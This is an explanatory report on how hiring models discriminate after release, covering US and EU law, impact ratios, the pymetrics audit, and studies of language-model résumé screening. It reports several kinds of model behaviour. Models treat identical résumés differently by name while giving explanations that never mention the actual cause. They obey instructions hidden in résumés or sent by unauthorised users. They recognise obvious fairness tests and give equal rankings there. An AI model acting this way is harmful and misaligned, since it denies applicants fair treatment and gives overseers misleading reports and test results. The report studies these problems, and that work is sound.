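# Discrimination by hiring models after release: why it is hard to detect and correct

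## How hiring models are used and what makes their discrimination hard to see

A hiring model is software that scores, ranks, recommends or rejects job applicants. Some hiring models are statistical formulas that a computer derived from records of past employees. Newer ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Employers use hiring models mainly because online forms bring in more résumés than a personnel department can read. The practice predates chatbots. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* cites an industry survey in which 55% of US human resources leaders already used predictive algorithms in hiring. A few large companies write their own models, while others buy them from a vendor, which may supply the same product to hundreds of employers. A model is released when a vendor sells it or an employer switches it on, and it begins to affect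 real applicants.

The law forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex, age, disability and certain other traits, known as protected characteristics, whether a person or a program sorts the applicants. Enforcing that rule against a hiring model is difficult because discrimination can be absent from the vendor's tests and appear only after release, when real people apply under settings the vendor did not choose. By then the evidence is spread across several places, and rejected applicants, who have the strongest motive to look for it, have the least of it.

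### One application, from training data to rejection

In testimony to the US Congress, a former head of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law divided hiring into sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection (Yang, 2020, *Ensuring a Future That Advances Equity in Algorithmic Employment Decisions*). During screening, employers weed out applicants, and a hiring model can reject someone before any person has read the résumé.

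When a woman applies online for a sales job, what happens to her application depends on choices the hiring model's vendor made long before. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure. The vendor assembles a table with one row for each person a firm has hired. Some columns record how that person performed, and the rest hold information from the application. The vendor then picks an outcome to predict, such as revenue brought in or months on the job, and decides which columns the computer may use. One program, the trainer, searches the data for the formula that best predicts the outcome. That formula, the screener, takes in a new applicant's details and returns a score. Finally, the vendor checks the screener on rows kept out of the training.

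Discrimination can enter at each of these choices. If the outcome is a human judgement, such as whom managers hired or how they rated staff, the formula reproduces whatever bias those managers had. Yang recounts how Amazon trained a résumé screener on ten years of applications, most of them from men, and the screener marked down résumés that mentioned a women's chess club or an all-women college. Those phrases were proxies, features that reveal a protected characteristic without naming it. Home address can also be a proxy, because people who live near work tend to stay longer, but in segregated American cities a postcode is also a fair guide to race.

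The spreadsheet also lacks outcomes for the applicants the firm turned away, a defect that is harder to see. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and so hires only the women who interviewed poorly. A formula trained on his hires will underrate women in general, and nothing in the spreadsheet shows why.

Instead of using the spreadsheet, a vendor may write instructions for a general-purpose language model that another company trained. The vendor then does not hold the training data either.

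The retailer then chooses its settings. It writes the job description, marks some requirements as compulsory, may weight some skills above others, and sets a cut-off, such as showing recruiters only the top tenth of the list. These settings can discriminate even if the vendor built the formula carefully. For example, Yang points out that a maximum number of years of experience shuts out qualified older workers.

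The applicant now submits her résumé, and the model returns a score. If it falls below the cut-off, she is probably out of the process. Applicants who advance usually meet a person at some stage, while rejected ones "rarely get a human look", Goodman writes in *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability* (2025). If a recruiter sees her application, the recruiter can still pass over her or move up someone ranked lower. If she is rejected at either stage, she receives a standard message weeks later saying that the firm has chosen other candidates. The message typically gives no score or reason, and she may not know that a model was involved or which vendor supplied it.

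| Step | Record | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Past workers' data, chosen outcome, code, test results | Vendor, or the developer of an underlying language model |
| Settings | Requirements, weights, cut-off | Employer |
| Application | Résumé and answers; sometimes a voluntary form on race and sex | Applicant and employer |
| Score | Score, rank, version of the model | Vendor's system; the employer sees part of it |
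| Recruiter's decision | Who advanced, and any overriding of the score | Employer |
| Rejection | A short message | Applicant and employer |

Contracts vary, so the right-hand column describes only a common arrangement. A vendor that hosts an employer's whole recruitment system may store all these records and still lack permission to analyse them. Some records may not exist. Goodman quotes the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa's warning about systems that eliminate applicants from protected groups without recording it.

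### What the law counts as discrimination

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. It is unlawful even when the employer bears no ill will and relies on accurate statistics. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a firm that wants managers who will stay, finds that women leave sooner on average, and therefore prefers men. That preference is illegal whether a person or software applies it.

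Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The US Supreme Court recognised it as a form of discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both excluded black workers disproportionately. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without discriminatory intent. Congress added the rule to Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, in 1991.

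A claim that reaches trial now has three steps, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). First, the applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would do less harm.

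The office, which gives legal advice inside the US Justice Department, described those steps while attacking how the government had applied them. In its June 2026 opinion, it concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency Yang once led, are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers towards race-based decisions. The office would presume most selection procedures to be job-related and require applicants to show, from their first court filing onwards, that the specific practice caused the gap. Applicants normally make that filing before a court has ordered the employer to open its records, so those rejected by software would need the evidence before they had a way to get it.

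The DOJ opinion does not bind courts or states. It does not amend Title VII, and private and state-law claims remain available, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But President Trump had already told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). Applicants and their lawyers therefore increasingly have to prove disparate-impact cases themselves.

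European Union law makes a roughly parallel distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs when an employer treats someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify the criterion as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A model that subtracts points for being a woman would fall under the first category in both the EU and the United States, while a model that subtracts points for career breaks would most naturally raise a question under the second.

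### Reading an impact ratio

The usual first check for disparate impact compares selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who advance. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 100 of the men and 70 of the women advance to the next stage. The selection rate is 10% for men and 7% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the ratio for women is 0.07 / 0.10 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8, like this one, is a sign of possible disparate impact.

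The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, and its official status is uncertain. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw the Guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's published agenda projected that the withdrawal would become final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, without changing how other agencies apply the Guidelines. The rule's arithmetic would still be useful if the Guidelines were withdrawn.

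A ratio of 0.70 is a warning and falls well short of a finding of unlawful discrimination. The employer may be able to justify the practice, which is what the second legal step is for. With a tenth as many applicants, a gap of this size could easily be chance. And the figure may not describe any single practice. Suppose the 2,000 people had in fact applied for two different vacancies:

| Vacancy | Men applying | Men advancing | Women applying | Women advancing |
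|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 750 | 90 (12%) | 375 | 45 (12%) |
| Support | 250 | 10 (4%) | 625 | 25 (4%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 1,000 | 70 (7%) |

Within each vacancy, men and women advance at the same rate, so the impact ratio is 1.00. The overall ratio is 0.70 because a larger share of the women applied where fewer people advance. There may be a real injustice behind that (perhaps the sales job was advertised mostly to men), but the résumé scoring did not cause it. A healthy overall ratio can also hide a vacancy in which women do badly. Telling these situations apart requires records for each vacancy and each stage, which the employer holds.

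The cut-off matters too, and here the trouble with testing before release starts to show. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve for each sex, with the same spread, and women's average lies a fifth of a standard deviation below men's. Let c be the cut-off, in standard deviations above the men's average, and Φ(c) the share of men who score below it. The impact ratio is then

[1 − Φ(c + 0.2)] / [1 − Φ(c)]

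and it falls as c rises. An employer that lets half the men through (c = 0) lets through about 42% of the women, a ratio of 0.84. Another employer buys the same model, draws the same mix of applicants, and admits only the top 10% of men. About 7% of the women pass, and the ratio is 0.69. The first employer is on the safe side of the four-fifths rule and the second is not, though nobody has altered a line of the model. A vendor that tested with the lenient cut-off could report a passing result in good faith.

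### Kinds of opacity

A model is opaque when applicants, employers, regulators or even its vendor cannot see how it reaches its results, or what those results are. In her 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity that people tend to treat as one.

Burrell describes three kinds of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy. Vendors treat their formulas as trade secrets, and Yang told Congress that many do not disclose how inputs lead to a decision. The second is lack of technical knowledge. Reading code and statistical output takes specialist training, so a recruiter, a judge or a rejected salesperson could receive the complete files and learn nothing from them. The third is the complexity of the model itself, which even specialists cannot follow. Yang mentions a résumé-screening service that found its model's strongest predictors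 of success were being named Jared and having played lacrosse at school. Someone could spot that because two features stood out. When thousands of features each contribute a little, and in combination, there may be no short, accurate explanation of why one applicant scored 61 and another 74.

Even without these three difficulties, discrimination in hiring would be hard to detect because the evidence is split among the vendor, the employer and the applicants. Calculating an impact ratio for one version of one model requires the model's scores, the employer's cut-off and decisions, and the sex or race of every applicant, including those who declined to state it. The vendor has the scores but may never learn who got an interview. The employer knows who got an interview but cannot look inside the model or compare its own results with those of the vendor's other customers. A rejected applicant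 knows her own sex, age and result, but not those of the thousands of other applicants. According to Brookings, a plaintiff would often need hiring data on many other candidates. The split also affects whom applicants sue. In the US case *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected applicants have sued the vendor.

A remedy for one kind of opacity may not help with another. Publishing the source code would end the secrecy but leave the model just as complex. Hiring an expert provides the missing skill but not access to the employer's files. When evidence is split between organisations, someone needs the authority to combine their records and permission to hold sensitive data about race or disability while doing so.

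### The case that software is easier to examine than people

These problems count against hiring models only if human recruiters' decisions are easier to examine, and Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue that they are not. People accused of discriminating may lie about their reasons, or may not know them. A manager who says that a candidate "seemed like a good worker" has given a reason that could mean almost anything, and psychological research gives little basis for trusting even sincere explanations of people's choices.

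The classic evidence of human bias shows the limits of what outsiders can prove. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name. Those with white-sounding names drew 50% more calls for interview. This established discrimination in the labour market but not in any one manager's decision, because nobody can repeat that decision with only the name changed.

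Kleinberg and colleagues concede that no one can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code, but argue that an investigator can run it instead. With a screener, the investigator can change the name, the college or the career break on an application and see whether the score moves, then do the same for a whole population of applicants. They can also test the trainer, the algorithm that produces the screener, by feeding it invented data in which black workers are the more productive group. If the resulting screener still prefers white applicants, something is wrong with the trainer.

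Building the model also forces the firm to specify an outcome to predict, whereas a manager can leave "good worker" undefined. If the firm says it chose punctuality because it values punctuality most, a lawyer can compare that claim with years of its promotion decisions. An investigator can retrain the model on a different outcome and measure how much of the gap between men and women goes away. Disputes over business necessity can then be settled partly by measurement, because the software can produce alternative rankings and calculate how much predicted performance the firm would give up for each reduction in disparate impact.

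Discrimination also looks easier to correct in a model than in managers, for the same reasons. An employer that sends its managers on bias training will struggle to find out whether it worked, but it can retrain a model and check the result the next morning. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's managers give every woman the lowest rating, whatever her sales. A model without data on sex has to treat ratings the same way for everybody, so it underrates the women. A model with that data can learn that the ratings predict nothing for women and disregard those ratings. This fix would require information that discrimination law generally bars employers from using.

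This is a strong argument about what is possible. According to the paper, the benefits are not automatic, and without safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. The benefits depend on three things.

First, someone must keep the training records, the list of permitted inputs, the chosen outcome and the training procedure, and make them available for examination. In the United States, the current pressure is to require less record-keeping. *The Big Ten*, the law firm Constangy's guide to the EEOC's agenda, lists both a proposed rule to rescind record-keeping requirements and the withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines.

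The second is that the models are retained. The argument applies where trainer, screener and dataset are "all fixed, stored objects that can be inspected". The 2019 paper put hiring in that category and contrasted it with web search, where systems change so fast that nobody can reconstruct what a user saw on a given day. A hiring model that uses another company's language model may now be closer to web search. If the developer has since replaced that language model, an investigator cannot rerun a rejection from last year.

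The third is access for outsiders, which varies widely in quality. Brookings compares audits of two vendors. The auditor of HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments, reviewed the documentation of a single assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders, but did not analyse the company's data or test its models. Pymetrics, which sells game-like tests, gave researchers at Northeastern University data and source code. They examined seven models, some of them picked at random, ran invented data through the code, and kept the right to publish. Even so, the researchers did not disclose bias statistics for the finished models. Brookings accepts that algorithms can be more transparent than human decisions, but adds that nobody had yet systematically analysed what employment algorithms do in practice, because the systems are proprietary.

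Even if all three conditions were met, one gap would remain. Kleinberg and colleagues trace any discrimination in the screener to how people built it, through their choice of outcome, inputs and training procedure. This explains the formula but not the effects of a cut-off that an employer sets later, a change in who applies, or a recruiter who follows the ranking for some candidates and overrides it for others. Kleinberg and colleagues note that proper regulation would make each override visible, but this again depends on the employer keeping the record and someone else being allowed to read it.

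## Bias that appears when a test is made realistic

A vendor can test a hiring model for discrimination before any employer uses it. The best-documented example is pymetrics, which sells game-like tests and opened its source code to researchers at Northeastern University. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) reports that the company released a model only after it passed the four-fifths rule on a large sample of past players. The researchers found that the check worked as the company claimed, but they could not establish that a model that passed would treat real applicants the same way.

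### What pymetrics checked

To get a hiring model from pymetrics, an employer had 50 to 100 of its best performers in the job play twelve short computer games. The software turned each person's play into 64 measurements and searched for a formula that distinguished these employees from a comparison group in pymetrics' database. Applicants then played the same games, and the model rated those who scored at or above the 70th percentile "highly recommended", those between the 50th and the 70th "recommended", and the rest "not recommended".

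Before release, a data scientist ran the formula on a separate set of people, typically more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their sex and race. Pymetrics balanced this set so that each group had an equal share. The software calculated the impact ratio at the 50th and 70th percentiles, and if the worst-off group's ratio was below 0.8 at either, the data scientist looked for another combination of measurements. If no combination passed, pymetrics did not release a formula.

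The auditors read the code and confirmed that it calculated the ratio correctly for seven groups, two by sex and five by race or ethnicity. The formula itself never received a player's sex or race. They then posed as a dishonest employer, feeding in invented data about top performers, and failed to get a biased model past the check. But they found that the software didn't force data scientists to run the check before uploading a model. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable.

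The auditors also looked at missing data. When a player skipped a game, the software filled the gap with the median value, and some groups had more gaps than others. The auditors tried other ways of filling the gaps, and the model they tested still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

Pymetrics funded this audit through a grant to the university. It paid before the auditors delivered their findings, and they kept the final say over what they published. The agreed scope matters more for interpreting the result, because the auditors had promised not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. A model can satisfy the rule for race and sex separately but fail it for a combination of the two. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the model passes 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 black men and 40 black women. The impact ratio is 0.91 for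 both women and black applicants, but black women pass at only two-thirds the rate of white women and black men.

### Why a pass on the sample may not hold

The test sample was made up of people who had applied to pymetrics' earlier clients and then answered an optional survey. According to the company, more than 75% of players answered it, and an internal study of four clients' applicants suggested that willingness to answer did not differ much between groups. Wilson and colleagues found this reassuring, but they were less able to judge whether past applicants resembled future ones because they did not know who the earlier clients were.

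Suppose, for example, that 30% of men and 30% of women in the test sample pass, giving an impact ratio of 1.00. The employer then advertises the job, and half the men who apply come from a rival firm whose staff play the games much as the employer's own top performers do. Half of the men from the rival firm pass, along with 30% of the other men and 30% of the women. The same formula that passed the test now selects 40% of men and 30% of women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.75.

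Pymetrics told the auditors that it repeated the four-fifths check on actual applicants, and withdrew and retrained any model that failed. The auditors called this a reasonable safeguard, because many things can make real applicants differ from a sample. But they did not audit these later checks, so their finding that pymetrics passed covers only the test before release.

The formula took in the same 64 measurements for every employer. A hiring model built on a large language model reads ordinary text, and the employer writes much of it, including the job description, a paragraph about the company, and an instruction to be selective. A vendor can hardly test the model on wording that its customers have not yet written.

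### Adding an employer's own words

Karvonen and Marks (2025) measured the effect of such wording in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Karvonen is an independent researcher, and Marks works at Anthropic, which makes one of the models they tested. They tested three leading commercial models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four models that anyone can download and run (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3).

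Karvonen and Marks ran a paired-résumé test. They took 120 real information technology résumés, dropped nine very long ones, and gave each of the rest the name and pronouns of a black or white man or woman. The model had to say yes or no to interviewing the candidate. Since nothing else on the résumé changed, any difference between the groups' interview rates came from the name and pronouns.

Every prompt also carried one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another warned of legal consequences and prohibited favouring disadvantaged groups as firmly as penalising them. A third told the model to look for hidden assumptions in the job requirements, and the fourth set out several paragraphs of fair-hiring principles. Two earlier studies had found that instructions like these largely removed bias, and that seemed to hold in the simple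 version of the test. Averaged over the four instructions, no model's race gap exceeded two percentage points. The gaps between men and women were also small, except that GPT-4o already favoured women by almost four points.

Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer would supply. They named the company, gave the job's location and pasted in a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. The table shows how the race gap changed when the company was Meta. Each figure is the interview rate for black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. The last column shows the gap after a repair to the model's internals.

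| Model | Simple test | With Meta's details | With details, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.2 | 8.9 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 6.6 | not tested |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

The racial gap grew in all seven models, though it stayed small in Gemma-2. It always favoured black candidates over white ones. The sex gaps were mostly smaller and favoured women on average. This is still disparate treatment. If a model rejects a white man it would have accepted under another name, he has lost an interview because of his race or sex.

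Results varied a good deal between instructions, which the averages don't show. Under the short legal reminder, Mistral recommended 44% of black candidates and 30% of white ones, an impact ratio of 0.67 for white candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet recommended 64% and 53% under the same reminder, a ratio of 0.82. Claude would have passed the four-fifths rule even though it gave different answers to identical résumés in at least one pair out of nine. The rule was designed for groups of real applicants, whose qualifications differ, and is far too lenient when qualifications are identical.

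Other combinations had effects that were hard to predict. When the commercial models had to give a brief reason before answering, the race gap under Meta's details mostly disappeared. It came back when Karvonen and Marks added that the firm had more than 200 applicants, could interview ten and wanted only the top tenth. In that selective setting, with the instruction to look for hidden assumptions, GPT-4o recommended interviews for 12.6% of black candidates and 6.3% of white ones, a gap of only about six points but double the rate.

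Karvonen and Marks also tested whether the direction of the bias came from passages on Meta's careers page about welcoming people of varied backgrounds. Deleting those passages left gaps of a similar size for the commercial models, as did using Palantir's careers page and a job in Texas. So the cause remains unknown, and an employer could not have avoided the effect by deleting the obvious phrases.

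Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the bias either. Karvonen and Marks searched them for references to race or sex, by keyword and with the help of another model, and found none. They then examined the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, this time producing a longer chain of reasoning, changed its answer when the name changed. None of those explanations mentioned race or sex. In one pair, the résumé described some 20 years of military IT work. The model recommended an interview for Tamika Williams, citing transferable skills, but rejected Todd Baker, citing a lack of experience in modern technology companies. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would have found it sensible.

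This experiment supports Kleinberg and his co-authors' argument that software is easier to examine than people. Karvonen and Marks found the 63 cases because they could give a model the same résumé again under a different name. But they found them only when they added the company's text, which earlier tests had left out.

A later study, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), used Japanese résumés and a Japanese company setting and found that five models favoured women, even when explicitly instructed to be fair. This suggests that neither the advantage for women nor the failure of such instructions is limited to American prompts.

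### Repairing the model from the inside

An instruction to disregard race and sex leaves that information in place. Karvonen and Marks tried removing it instead. As a language model processes a résumé, each of its layers represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called an activation. This list can be treated as a point in space, and researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in that space. Moving the point along that direction makes the rest of the model treat the text more like an example of the concept.

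To find the direction for race, Karvonen and Marks ran the model on short invented scenarios about black and white people, taken from an earlier study. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They divided each number by its usual spread, so that a few large numbers would not dominate, and scaled the result to length one to get the direction u. They then measured how far along u each group's average lay and took the midpoint between them, b. They did the same for sex.

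During screening, the repair intercepts every activation v and replaces it with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the race direction. Suppose the average position is 6 for white-sounding text and 2 for black-sounding text, so that b is 4. The repair moves an activation at 5.5 down by 1.5 and one at 2.5 up by 1.5, so both end at 4 and are otherwise unchanged. It makes this adjustment for race and sex at every layer and every word. Setting the position to zero would have been easier, but in early trials it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

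In the downloadable models, the repair reduced the average race gap under Meta's details to below one point. It also worked for General Motors' details combined with selective hiring. Karvonen and Marks report that the gap never exceeded 2.5 points, but that figure is also an average over the four instructions. Under a single instruction, the repaired Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points in one setting and white candidates by 4.5 points in another.

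The repair also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by about one percentage point or less for three of the models and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. It also changed how many candidates were recommended. Before the repair, Gemma-3 12B recommended about 48% of white and 59% of black candidates for Meta. Afterwards it recommended 67% of both. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to raise the cut-off again. As the bell-curve example in the previous section showed, a stricter cut-off can widen a gap between groups, so the employer would then need to repeat the bias test.

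Applying the repair requires access to the model's activations. A vendor that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has this access, but a vendor that sends résumés to OpenAI or Google and gets text back does not, nor does an employer that buys the finished product. Only the developer could make the change to the commercial models in the table, which is why their last column is empty. The repair works while the model runs, without retraining, so a vendor with access could add it after release. The method derives the direction from invented scenarios, so installing it doesn't require knowing any real applicant's race, though checking that it has worked on real applicants would.

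Karvonen and Marks tested only two traits, each with two values. They did not look for directions for age, disability or pregnancy. To cover those traits, someone would have to build scenarios for each one and then show that the model represents it simply enough for the method to work.

### Amazon's tool and the proxy problem

Amazon's engineers ran into the limits of a narrower repair years earlier. Their résumé screener, described in the previous section, had learned to mark down résumés that mentioned women's clubs and colleges. Dastin reported for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) that the company had been building the tool since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars, and noticed by 2015 that it did not rate men and women evenly for technical jobs.

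The engineers edited the programs to treat the offending terms as neutral, but people who spoke to Reuters said the software could still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. It already favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés. These verbs don't refer to sex and may be relevant to engineering, so an engineer could not be sure that deleting them would remove only the bias.

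Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* dates the end of the project to early 2017 and attributes it to fear of further proxies. Amazon had found one proxy but had no way to show that it had found them all. Dastin's article also reports that the software was returning results almost at random, so discrimination was not its only fault. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. If so, the company caught the problem before it denied anyone a job, and Privacy International's title overstates what happened.

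Karvonen and Marks tested a modern version of the same problem by removing names from the résumés and adding a line that said the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white with broadly comparable standing (Georgetown or Emory). Removing names is the most obvious precaution, but when the test included Meta's details, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B still each favoured the candidates from the black colleges by an average of 7.6 points.

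The internal repair reduced this gap too, although Karvonen and Marks had derived the race direction without using any colleges. Amazon's engineers had to think of each suspicious word, whereas the internal repair handles any cue that the model represents along the same direction. It would presumably miss a cue that affects the score by another route, as "executed" might if the model associated it only with competence. Researchers are still looking for such cues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compares anonymised résumés with and without subtle cultural markers across 18 language models.

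### Newer models and conflicting results

The models that Karvonen and Marks tested have since been superseded, and audits of newer ones give a more favourable picture of name bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026), the audit that deals most directly with readiness for use, began with 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market, in fields from software to surgery. For each job, the researchers had a language model write a résumé with exactly the required qualifications. They then produced 14 variants by removing one to three of those qualifications or adding one to three that the employer would prefer, which made 210 résumés in total. Human experts compared a selection of pairs of these résumés and agreed with the intended order about 80% of the time.

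Four downloadable models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) then evaluated every résumé 20 times. The experiment covered six ways of asking for a judgement: a yes or no answer, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of four.

The form of the question strongly affected whether the models' answers reflected qualifications at all. Removing three required qualifications lowered every model's average score out of 100 in at least 13 of the 14 jobs, but it made shortlisting less frequent in 12 jobs for DeepSeek and only two for Nemotron. In one software job, MiniMax's average score dropped from 72 to about 60, yet it still shortlisted the candidate every time. The models did worse when choosing between two candidates. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second,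 and Nemotron and DeepSeek picked it less than half the time when it came first.

To test for bias, Roy and colleagues gave each résumé 80 Indian names, half with men's first names and half with women's. Some of the surnames were associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, and the others were not. They found no statistically significant difference in scores or shortlisting, and in the main text they report little or no name bias in any of the four models. But in the appendix they report a parallel test with names associated with five racial and ethnic groups in the United States, in which 29 comparisons between groups were significant, all of them in Nemotron. Nemotron's median score for the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé was 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. An employer with a cut-off of 80 would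 typically have rejected the surgeon under the first set of names and interviewed them under the second. "Little or no bias" is a fair summary of the other three models, but not of Nemotron.

Individual scores also varied in ways the averages don't show. After two qualifications were removed from a résumé, GPT-OSS scored it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Of the two surnames, only Nadar belongs to the protected category. But other pairs differed just as much in the opposite direction, and with so many comparisons, some gaps this large were almost certain to appear. These examples are better evidence of erratic scoring than of caste bias.

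A second part of the study found that the models often followed instructions that came from unauthorised users or were hidden in a résumé, unless the surrounding software separated that text from the screening rules.

*Can AI Judge You?* does not refute Karvonen and Marks, because the two studies differ in almost every way that seems to matter. Roy and colleagues used different models, looked mostly at scores rather than yes-or-no answers in their name tests, and did not add a company's culture page or an instruction to pass only the top tenth of candidates.

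Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, come closer to testing the current commercial models. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant gap after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points. This is strong evidence of improvement in simple tests. But the prompts were deliberately minimal, and in 2025 the models looked fair with simple prompts but not with longer ones. Somebody still needs to test the newer models with an employer's full text.

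Vohra and Ravikiran also found a reason to doubt the standard paired test. When they showed models four identical applications under names of different races and later asked what the request had been for, the models' unprompted answers usually identified a test of fairness or bias. In every such case, the models had ranked the four candidates as equal. They also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties may just reflect identical text. Either way, a tie in such an obvious test reveals little about how a model will treat real résumés. When the researchers disguised the comparison by also varying the candidates' quality, only about 2% of the models' unprompted answers identified a fairness test.

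Other recent studies disagree even about who benefits. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) made nine models choose between equally qualified candidates and found that white men generally fared worst, though GPT-5 chose almost evenly. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave men estimates 1% to 3% higher than women with the same work history, education and skills. Part of that gap came from descriptions the researchers attached, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, but in several models the name, title and pronouns had a separate effect. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. An employer that tested only interview recommendations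 might therefore conclude that its model favours women, then use it to set salary offers that are lower for women.

### What a better test could catch

These results suggest that a test should use the employer's real job description, company text and cut-off, and should cover every output the employer means to rely on. If the model compares candidates, the tester should shuffle their order. Vohra and Ravikiran also propose planting a known bias in the data and checking that the test detects it, because otherwise a finding of no bias may only mean that the test was too weak.

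Weak tests are easy to build. In a paired test, the margin of error on the gap is roughly

1.96 × √(d / n)

where n is the number of pairs and d is the share of pairs in which the two résumés get different answers. Each interview gap in Karvonen and Marks's tables comes from a little over 200 pairs. If one pair in ten gets different answers, the margin is about four percentage points, so a measured gap of zero could conceal a real one of three. Reducing the margin to one point takes nearly 4,000 pairs.

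Software makes that affordable. Keita and colleagues planned almost 1.5 million requests for one academic paper. Staff at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup have automated the whole procedure so that a vendor can repeat it whenever it retrains a model. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models write the résumés, insert signals of sex, age, disability and other traits, and produce a report with nine measures of fairness. In a trial run, the share of candidates who stayed on the shortlist looked fine for every trait, but a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking gave borderline warnings. One of the nine measures also gave a borderline warning for the neutral résumés, which had no added signals. A vendor that acts on every warning will therefore respond to some false alarms, but if it chooses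 a measure after seeing the results, it can nearly always find one that its model passes.

A sensible division of the testing would have the vendor supply the software and the employer run it with its own text and cut-off, before switching the model on and again after each change to either. The vendor cannot know what its customers will write, and the employer may lack the skill to design an experiment. Such tests would have exposed the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, even if nobody understood why a careers page produces them.

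Synthetic résumés make the models look more accurate than they are. When Castleman and colleagues replaced résumés written by language models with real ones from an online forum, the rate at which the models picked the better-qualified candidate fell by an average of nine percentage points. A test also covers only the traits and proxies its designer thought to include, which was Amazon's problem.

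The paired test has a deeper limitation, because it holds qualifications constant. It can show that a model treats Emily and Lakisha differently when their résumés match, which is evidence of disparate treatment, but it cannot show disparate impact, which arises from differences between real groups' résumés. Suppose a model subtracts ten points for any career break. It will give a man and a woman with the same break the same score, so it will pass any paired test of names. If women in the actual applicant pool have taken more breaks, it will still reject more women. The test that pymetrics ran on its past players measures disparate impact, but only among the people in the sample. To find out whether it has occurred in a particular vacancy, someone has to count who applied and who got through.

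## What changes after release: replaced models, AI-written résumés and retraining

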